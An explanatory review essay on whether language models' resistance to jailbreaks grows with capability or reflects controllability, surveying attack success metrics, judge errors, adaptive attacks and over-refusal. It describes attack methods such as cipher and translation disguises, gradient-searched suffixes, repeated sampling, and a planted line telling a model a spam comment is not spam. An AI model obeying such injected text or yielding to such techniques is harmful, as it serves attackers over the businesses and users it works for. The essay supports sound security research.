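# Whether jailbreak robustness tracks capability or controllability in language models

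## Jailbreaks, capability and controllability

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, or the software around it, break rules that its developer trained into it or that the business deploying it set. In a typical example, a model refuses a plain request for help with a weapon, then answers when the same person presents the request as role-play or encodes it in a cipher. Jailbreak robustness is how hard it is for a given attacker with a given budget to find such an input.

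Researchers disagree about whether jailbreak robustness comes from general competence. If it does, it will improve as models do, without separate work on defences. If it doesn't, developers have to build it and keep rebuilding it, and a developer with other priorities can release a very capable model with poor defences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing of leading models, describes the first possibility as what one "might have expected" before looking at the evidence. The stakes have also risen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

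Another interpretation is that jailbreaks are evidence about a model's controllability more than its capability. If outsiders can talk a model out of its rules, it seems fair to doubt that its developer controls it. Whether that follows depends on what "control" means and who is supposed to have it.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives a compact formal definition. Start with a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to it and gets a jailbreak prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model produces a response $R$ to $P_j$. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. If it does, the jailbreak has succeeded. (The share of successes is the attack success rate, the field's most common metric.)

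The judge compares the response with the original request and ignores the disguised one. If an attacker disguises a request for dangerous instructions as a request for a short story, the attack counts as a success only if the story contains the instructions. A judge that used the disguised request would count any competent story as a success.

The phrase "would normally refuse" also matters, because a model that answers the plain request has no working rule for an attacker to get around. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats baseline safety, meaning behaviour on undisguised requests, as a separate property from jailbreak robustness. Two systems can have the same record on plain requests but differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. The rule can also concern matters other than weapons. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a paper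 on attacks against applications that run on language models, includes any behaviour that the developer trained the model to withhold or that the application's standing instructions forbid, such as swearing.

A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works across many forbidden requests to the same system. It matters more than a one-off success because the attacker develops it once and can then ask the follow-up questions that a complicated project requires. An attack's ability to work on other models is a separate property, which researchers call transferability.

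Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms as synonyms. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a user's message or in outside data, such as a web page or an email, to make the model break its deployment rules or act against its user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* uses terms from computer intrusion to distinguish the two, treating injection as the way the attacker's text gets in and jailbreaking as the way that text then gets the model past its constraints. One attack can do both, but an injection may not involve anything the model would ordinarily refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a web page that tells visiting language models to add a certain link to their answers. Adding a link is harmless in itself, but the user never asked for this one, and it may lead somewhere malicious.

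### The model and the system around it

The public rarely uses a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues define a model as the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as content filters and a chat interface. Safeguards can be part of the model or of the system around it. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines harmful requests, while filters check inputs or outputs without changing the model, and block or rewrite whatever they flag.

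Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add an earlier place to intervene, the training data. They also distinguish methods that suppress a capability from methods that try to remove it, which helps explain why jailbreaks are possible. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, so the model still has the knowledge but has learned not to offer it, and a jailbreak gets the model to use an ability it already had. If a developer could keep the relevant knowledge out of the model, a jailbreak could not draw it out, though Siddiqui and colleagues point to evidence that traces of knowledge can survive unlearning.

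Either a model or the safeguards around it can block a jailbreak. A weak model behind an excellent filter may be very hard to jailbreak through the company's website, but it loses that protection when someone runs it on a private computer without the filter. A comparison of commercial chatbots therefore compares models together with whatever each company has put around them, and an outsider usually can't tell which layer stopped a given attack. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark to run on both bare models and "guardrailed" systems, and they expect the guardrailed systems to do better. To judge whether capability brings robustness, a reader needs to know which of the two a study tested.

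A developer can also easily make a system look robust by training it to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests that are phrased oddly. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe," Maple and colleagues recommend reading robustness scores alongside capability scores.

### From several benchmarks to one capability score

Capability is what a model can do, which is separate from what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

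Researchers estimate capability from benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Some studies use only one, such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) or MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam). Any single benchmark favours models that are good at its subject, so other studies combine several. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability, describes a simple way to combine them.

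They begin with a table $B$ that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. They standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that an easy test and a hard one carry the same weight. Then they find the first principal component, $PC_1$. If every model is a point in a space with one axis per benchmark, this is the direction along which the points spread out most. Each model's capability score is its position along that direction:

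$$\text{Capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

An invented case with three models and two tests shows the arithmetic.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 1, standardised | Test 2, standardised | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.22 | −1.41 | −1.87 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.37 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the direction of greatest spread runs diagonally between the two axes and gives each test a weight of about 0.71. Model C's score is 0.71 × 1.22 plus 0.71 × 0.71, or 1.37. With more than two tests, the weights usually differ, and a test that correlates more strongly with the others gets a larger weight.

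Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Among the chat models in their sample, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. These models are now old, but the method works equally well on newer ones.

Such a score is relative to the group of models. Zero means average for the group, and adding a much stronger model would lower the other models' scores. For the chat models, the first component captured about 71% of the variation in benchmark results, so the score misses some differences between models, and some of these might matter for jailbreaks. For example, skill at reading ciphers could affect a model's behaviour under attack without changing its general score much.

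### Controllability and the parties who may hold it

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour "in a desired way", which includes adjusting or halting it. Engineers have a formal literature on this, including ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification whose topics include how control passes between a system and whoever takes over from it. Because behaviour has to be desired by somebody, it makes little sense to call a model controllable without saying by whom.

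A deployed language model involves four parties, whose instructions OpenAI ranks by level of authority. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The two companies use different terms, and OpenAI's use of "developer" is easy to misread.

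| Party | Position | OpenAI's term | Askell and Carlsmith's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and sets the rules that nobody else may override | OpenAI (root and system levels) | Anthropic |
| Deploying business | Builds a product on the model and directs it within those rules | Developer | Operator |
| User | Directs the model within the limits set by the first two | User | User |
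| Outsider | Writes a web page, email or file that the model happens to read | No authority by default | Not a principal |

"Developer" here always means the company that trained the model.

A party's authority also varies with the subject. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the developer's rule takes precedence. If the user asks the model to make fun of them, the user's request generally takes precedence, even though a default policy discourages abuse. A party can also delegate authority. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a shop instructs its customer-service model to take a customer's stated preferences into account for style only. The preferences include a closing phrase and a demand for any shipping discount the customer asks for. The correct reply uses the phrase but refuses free shipping, and OpenAI counts an error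 on either point as a failure.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows the contrast with capability. A business uses a model to sort blog comments into spam and not spam. One comment promotes a cryptocurrency and ends with a line telling language models that the comment is relevant and not spam. The correct label is spam. A model that labels it "not spam" has obeyed the spammer over the business, even though it may have understood the task, the comment, and that the last line was meant for it. A much weaker model might give the right answer only because it missed the line's meaning.

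Some writers on AI safety describe this as a distinction between capability and "aimability", which is how readily one can direct a system towards a given goal. Ren and colleagues list that distinction among arguments they call dubious, because they think intuition is a poor guide to whether two properties diverge in practice. Their caution is reasonable, since the spam example shows that the two can diverge in a single case but not how often they do across real models.

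Controllability also differs from obedience. Askell and Carlsmith write that supporting human oversight means not undermining the people with a legitimate role in checking the system, for example when they tell it to stop. It does not require doing whatever individual users ask. A model that obeyed every user would be easy to direct but also trivial to jailbreak. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) makes the related point that controllability is dual-use, since adversaries can try to steer a model too. On this view, a successful jailbreak transfers some control from the developer to the user.

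### How robustness might relate to each

Robustness could rise with capability, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request. It could be independent of capability if it depends on the money and labour that a developer puts into defence. It could also fall as capability rises. The UK AI Security Institute describes how an attacker and a capable model might converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot follow. These mechanisms can all operate at once, so the relation may differ between kinds of attack.

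The standard first test is a rank correlation, which measures how closely a ranking of models by capability matches a ranking of the same models by robustness. Ren and colleagues take a strong positive correlation as a sign that a safety benchmark largely measures capability, treat a correlation below 40% as low, and interpret a negative one as safety getting worse as models become more capable. Even a strong positive correlation wouldn't show that capability itself produces robustness, because the companies with the most capable models may also have the largest safety teams. Robustness could then rise with capability across the market even if it depended entirely on the safety work those companies chose to fund.

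Jailbreak robustness may be a poor measure of controllability, whether or not it tracks capability. A model that refuses every request is nearly impossible to jailbreak, but its users cannot direct it. A model with no refusal training, running on its owner's machines, may follow the owner's instructions faithfully and still give strangers whatever they ask for. Another model might refuse every weapons request, however cleverly phrased, yet follow an instruction planted in an email. Filters complicate the comparison further, because a developer whose filter catches a harmful answer has kept control of the system even though the model complied with the attacker.

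## How jailbreak robustness is measured

Measuring jailbreak robustness requires specifying an attacker, a budget and a judge. Changing any of these can alter the result more than replacing the model does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) attacked three small open models by translating forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The measured success rate was 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

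### Attempts and behaviours

The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR). A benchmark supplies a list of forbidden requests, called behaviours, and an attacker may try each one many times. ASR can therefore mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published figures generally count behaviours, although the name suggests attempts.

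The two versions can give very different impressions of a model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a public prompt-injection contest. Two of the models, both from 2025, show the range.

| Model | Successful attempts | Behaviours broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of about 12,000 | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of about 19,600 | 37 of 37 |

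Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable when measured by attempts, but just under three times as vulnerable when measured by behaviours. The attack success rate per attempt also combines results from skilled and unskilled attackers, so having many beginners can make a model look safer than it would against an expert.

ASR per behaviour has a different weakness, which is that it rises with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, GCG. (GCG uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request.) The first result was based on 392 responses per request, and GCG's on one. If a request had a 1% chance of success on each try, it would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken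 this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

### Success within *k* attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

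The contest's two rates give these results:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

An attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of jailbreaking the first model and 8 for the second. That difference matters much more to someone typing prompts by hand than to someone using a script. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that real attackers can automate thousands of attempts in parallel.

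### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that attempts do not affect each other. Neither is true in practice.

Requests differ in difficulty, so a formula that applies the average failure rate to every request can overestimate how many an attacker will break with repeated attempts. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of first attempts, but model A has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while model B always fails on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. After 50 attempts per request, an attacker will have broken model A on more than 99% of requests, as the formula predicts, but model B on only the same 10%.

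The contest results fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 320 attempts per behaviour on average. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the participants should have broken about 30 of the 37 behaviours, but they broke 13. Some of the gap may come from participants spreading their attempts unevenly across behaviours.

Feng and colleagues deal with this by giving each request its own success chance. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging over the requests gives, for a large number of attempts $N$,

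$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here ASR@$N$ is the share of requests that the attacker breaks within $N$ attempts, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The fraction is constant, so $\alpha$ determines how fast the risk grows with $N$. A small $\alpha$ means many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on any one attempt. For example, with $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many attempts would shrink the share of unbroken requests to about 40% of its former size, while under the simple formula it would shrink far faster.

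This method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a prompt's surface form did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

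Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes power laws like this one to requests with very low success rates. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found two clusters of behaviours that a single Beta curve could not fit. Some behaviours could be elicited on nearly every try, while a large share never appeared in 100 tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success does not follow a clean power law. The disagreement affects forecasts because a request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt will still fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time. A test of that length can't reliably distinguish it from a request that will never succeed.

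Attempts also affect each other, because attackers learn. Dziemian and colleagues saw successes against several models speed up partway through the contest, possibly because participants had found a template that worked and were reusing it. When this happens, the simple formula understates what a persistent attacker can do. A single ASR also doesn't show how much an attacker gains by switching between versions of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring union coverage, the share of requests that at least one version breaks. If three versions break 40%, 30% and 20% of requests, the headline figure is 40%, but together they could break between 40% and 90%, depending on how much their successes overlap.

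If a model's answers vary, an attacker can improve their odds by repeating the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in plain words. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted a success. With 100 responses per request, a judge that checked the content of the answers counted a success on half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues studied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it mostly left the single-attempt ASR at about 20%, but increased the chance of at least one success in 49 tries, because many requests that had almost no chance of succeeding now had a small chance on each try. In another test, they sent Llama 2 7B plain requests 50 times each at high temperature and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study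 had scored 88% with a different judge, so much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a model is to replay a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. Every model faces the same inputs and anyone can repeat the test, so it is convenient for comparing dozens of models. But developers also know the attacks, and if they have trained a model to refuse them, a low attack success rate shows only that the training covered the list. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it.

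*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The automated attacks generated a batch of prompts, scored the system's responses, and used the most promising prompts to write the next batch. More than 500 people also took part in an attack contest.

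Prompt Sandwiching, one of the 12 defences, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of its task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's own task, so repeating the request did not help. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every behaviour. A filter called PIGuard did better than most, with an attack success rate of 71%. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

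These results are strong evidence against trusting a low ASR on a fixed set. They are weaker evidence of how hard the defences are to break, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power. The 12 defences also came mostly from research papers, so a company's full set of safeguards might resist attacks better.

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Researchers on image recognition could check for this by removing all limits on the attacker, who could then replace the whole picture and should always succeed. If the attack still failed, something was wrong with the test. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) observed that this check did not carry over to language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often failed where skilled people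 succeeded. The paper concluded that automated tests probably overestimate robustness.

Fixed attack sets are a particular problem for claims that robustness tracks capability. If the developers of the most capable models also train most thoroughly against known attacks, robustness on a fixed set will rise with capability even if a new attack would break all the models equally easily.

### Expert time and computing cost

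Computer security has a tradition of rating systems by their work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break in. Two metrics apply this idea to jailbreaks.

Expert time to a universal jailbreak is the number of hours skilled people work before they find one. The UK AI Security Institute publishes such timings. Unlike ASR, this metric accounts for attackers learning and inventing new methods, so it better reflects a determined adversary. The result depends on who the experts are, what the developer tells them and how much access they have. When only a few teams take part, it also depends on luck. If a team stops without finding a universal jailbreak, its hours are only a lower bound on the time needed.

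The time it takes to find a jailbreak measures the discoverer's effort, which others don't have to repeat once the jailbreak is public. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates misuse using the probability that an attempt succeeds as a function of the time spent on it, with and without safeguards. The simulation also includes the release of a universal jailbreak as an event.

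The other metric counts computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, start from two models that both write a defamatory article within ten attempts. One complies at once and the other holds out for nine attempts, yet ASR after ten attempts is 100% for both. Counting attempts would separate these two models, but it would still treat a cheap attempt and an expensive one as equal. So they count floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens (word fragments) takes about

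$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. They add up the cost of running the target, the judge and any model that helps to write the attack, with an extra charge for attacks that compute gradients. They then plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent, a graph they call a risk-compute curve. Its main summary figure is the amount of computation at which an attack reaches 50% success. If the attack never gets that far within its budget, the figure is infinite.

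Ehghaghi and colleagues used three attacks. JailBroken picks at random from eight ready-made templates. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request after each failure. GCG, the gradient search, is by far the most expensive per step. They ran JailBroken and GCG on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models whose members received the same kind of safety training, with these results (computation in trillions of operations, ASR after ten steps):

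| Parameters | JailBroken: computation to 50% | JailBroken: ASR | GCG: computation to 50% | GCG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |

Breaking the largest model with GCG took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest. Part of that increase follows from the formula, because a larger target has a larger $N$, so each step takes more compute even if the attacker needs no more steps. The fall in GCG's ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence that size helped against GCG. Size hardly helped against templates, which still broke the largest model 94% of the time.

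Training made a larger difference at a fixed size. Tulu 3 is an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. After the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, templates succeeded 50% of the time and needed 52.4 trillion operations to do so. After the last stage, which rewarded answers that could be verified as correct, templates succeeded 90% of the time and needed only 25.7 trillion operations to reach 50%. Dedicated safety training had mixed effects on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, and that GCG's strings of characters were unlike anything in it. The computation needed to jailbreak the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold across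 categories of harm.

These experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, a limit of ten steps, and attacks that did not adapt to the defence. The metric also leaves out human skill. Attackers pay for access to commercial services, so the number of operations may be a poor guide to what an attack costs them.

### Judges and their errors

All these metrics need a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without them as a success. Some studies instead use a classifier, which is a model trained to label responses, or give a general-purpose language model written grading instructions.

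In 2024 many papers were reporting success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a more modest claim, a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge that scores how useful a response would be to the attacker:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

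"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and these ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A compliant response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had people label 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Phrase-matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking). This is partly because many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, an effect now known as the jailbreak tax.

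Phrase-matching can still overstate how often a jailbreak succeeds. The translation attack of Nguyen and colleagues has a success rate of 96.0% under phrase-matching, but 2.7% under a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Phrase-matching counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

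Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure a model's willingness and ability to help together, which biases comparisons of robustness against capable models. A weak model that tries to help with a crime but gets the details wrong will score lower than an equally willing capable model, and so look more robust. Souly and colleagues limited this bias by choosing questions that a moderately capable model can answer, but it could be large with harder questions.

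Newer judges also make many mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human labels on 596 responses. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of harmful responses it flags. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97, so it missed few harmful responses but wrongly flagged some harmless ones. Three general-purpose models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall of only 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. People labeled about 45% of the responses harmful. Based on Gao's figures, the classifier would give an ASR of about 53% on the same responses, and the general-purpose models would give about 36%, 8% and 3%.

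When Gao added a sentence of refusal before a harmful answer and left the answer itself unchanged, the general models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. These were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a leading model would probably do better. The experiment still shows how much a result can depend on the judge when the target's answers stay the same.

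Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and each error is independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time. An attack that tries hundreds of times and stops at the first flag can therefore look successful without getting a harmful response. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, saw this in an attack that makes up to 10,000 random changes to a prompt. In one comparison, its attack success rate was the highest of the attacks before they corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards.

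*A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels and found that four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses. Agreement between the judges didn't help much, since they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. Accuracy over a whole benchmark should therefore be higher than these results might suggest.

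### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which rules out comparing a one-try rate with a 392-try rate. The measurements must also be valid, which depends on the requests and the judge.

Some benchmarks include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one that classified a question about the paid subscription model of adult websites as harmful. They also checked ten of its requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that the requests supposedly broke, and found only one clear violation. The benchmark lowers a model's score for answering such questions, even though answering them is not a failure.

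The judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both models. Let $\alpha$ now stand for a model's true success rate under attack. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Two models could each have a true attack success rate of 50% but different measured rates. If the judge correctly flags 76% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, the measured rate is 46%. If it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, and the second looks much less robust only because the judge makes different errors on its responses.

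A judge can be less accurate on some models than on others. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance. If a judge's errors vary with the length or style of answers, and more capable models write differently, a study could find a false link between capability and robustness or miss a real one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, which few studies do.

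Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* let its labellers count wrong instructions as harmful if the model was clearly trying to comply, whereas StrongREJECT gives little credit to vague or unconvincing instructions. The first approach better measures whether a model keeps to its rules, and so its controllability, while the second comes closer to measuring how dangerous a response is.

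### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every message gets a perfect score on all these metrics, so a low ASR is good evidence of robustness only if the model still helps with legitimate requests.

The usual check is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system declines. The test should include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, because a crude defence is most likely to wrongly decline these. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like ordinary business text, so the filters they tested could not have caught them without blocking many more harmless inputs. These filters already had more false alarms than the other defences.

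Even small rates of over-refusal matter because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block about ten harmless requests for every attack it could stop. The developer may accept this error rate for questions about biological weapons, but the businesses and users who depend on the model lose some of their ability to direct it.

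The table lists the attacker used for each metric. Every metric except the last also depends on the judge's accuracy and needs to be reported with an over-refusal rate.

| Metric | Attacker assumed | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | Whoever made the attempts, skilled or not | How often a single try succeeds | Persistence, and which behaviours are weak |
| ASR per behaviour | Someone with a set number of tries at each behaviour | How much of the forbidden list is open to attack | How many tries each success took |
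| Success within *k* attempts | Someone who can repeat or automate attempts | How risk grows with persistence | Learning and differences between requests, if it uses the simple formula |
| ASR on a fixed attack set | Someone who copies known attacks | Resistance to old attacks | New attacks, and attacks designed for the defence |
| ASR under adaptive attack | Someone who studies the defence and has ample resources | Whether the defence can be broken | Cost, unless the study records it |
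| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | A skilled team with stated access | The effort of discovering a reusable attack | The ease of copying it, and variation between teams |
| Computation to 50% success | Someone running a specified automated attack | The computing cost of a likely success | Human skill and the actual price of access |
| Over-refusal rate | None | The share of harmless requests that the system declines | Resistance to attack |

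## The view that more capable models are harder to jailbreak

Many jailbreaks work by deceiving the model about a request's real purpose. Researchers who expect robustness to rise with capability argue that more capable models will be fooled less often, and that an attacker who is less capable than the model will eventually run out of ways to fool it.

### The argument from understanding

Refusal training can show a model only some examples of what to decline. A weak model may learn little more than a set of cues, such as words that are common in harmful requests, and an attacker can get past it by rewording the request. A more capable model is more likely to learn the purpose of the rule, and can then apply it to disguised requests that its developer didn't anticipate. It can also keep track of more of a conversation, so it may detect when someone has split a forbidden procedure into a dozen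 questions that look harmless individually.

If this is right, robustness should come without much over-refusal, since the model can tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

The other half of the argument is that an attacker has to anticipate how a model will respond to talk it out of its rules, which is easier when the attacker is more capable than the model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) examines what happens when red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) becomes a "weak-to-strong problem" because the target has become more capable than the attacker. Models improve much faster than people do, so human attackers would fall behind.

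Some early evidence supported this view. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites a 2022 finding by Ganguli and colleagues that larger models resisted human red-teamers better, although they compared only three sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

An obvious objection is that a model can understand exactly what an attacker wants and provide it anyway, as in OpenAI's spam example. People who hold the view can answer that refusal training gives the model its tendency to decline, and capability helps it recognise when to do so. That is plausible, but it means capability only strengthens the effect of refusal training, so a very capable model without that training would gain no robustness from its capability.

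It is also unclear whether a target becomes safe once it is more capable than its attacker. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* points to superhuman systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) that remained vulnerable. In the board game Go, attackers have beaten programs stronger than any human by steering them into blunders, without being better players overall. The comparison is imperfect because a language model can perhaps reason about whether its opponent is trying to trick it, while a Go program can't. But an attacker needs only one weakness, and a target that is better on average may still have one.

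### The prediction in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, contains the best-known forecast of models that resist jailbreaks. In July 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which outperforms the company's typical employee. An outside evaluator retrains the model on public data about biological weapons and finds it frighteningly good at guiding amateurs. But the model is "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so it is of little use to terrorists while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. In August, the company tells the US president that it has "hammered out" the jailbreaks typical of earlier models.

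Panfilov and colleagues cite the scenario as predicting systems that are impossible to jailbreak, which slightly overstates its wording. The scenario's claim also depends on the company keeping the model on its own servers. The evaluator got dangerous help by retraining the model, and a thief who stole a copy could do the same without a jailbreak.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't attribute the robustness to capability alone. Earlier in the story, OpenBrain uses AI systems to train its models on a written specification of how they should behave, until the models memorise it and learn to reason about its principles. Agent-3-mini therefore benefits from both greater ability and better training, and the story gives no way to separate their effects. Its robustness also doesn't mean that OpenBrain has solved alignment, since the company's next model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo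 and colleagues describe much of the scenario as guesswork, and the months in question are still in the future.

### Attackers and targets of different capability

Panfilov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the view. They had language models attack other language models, using more than 600 attacker–target pairs with 29 targets. The models came from several families and varied widely in size and capability.

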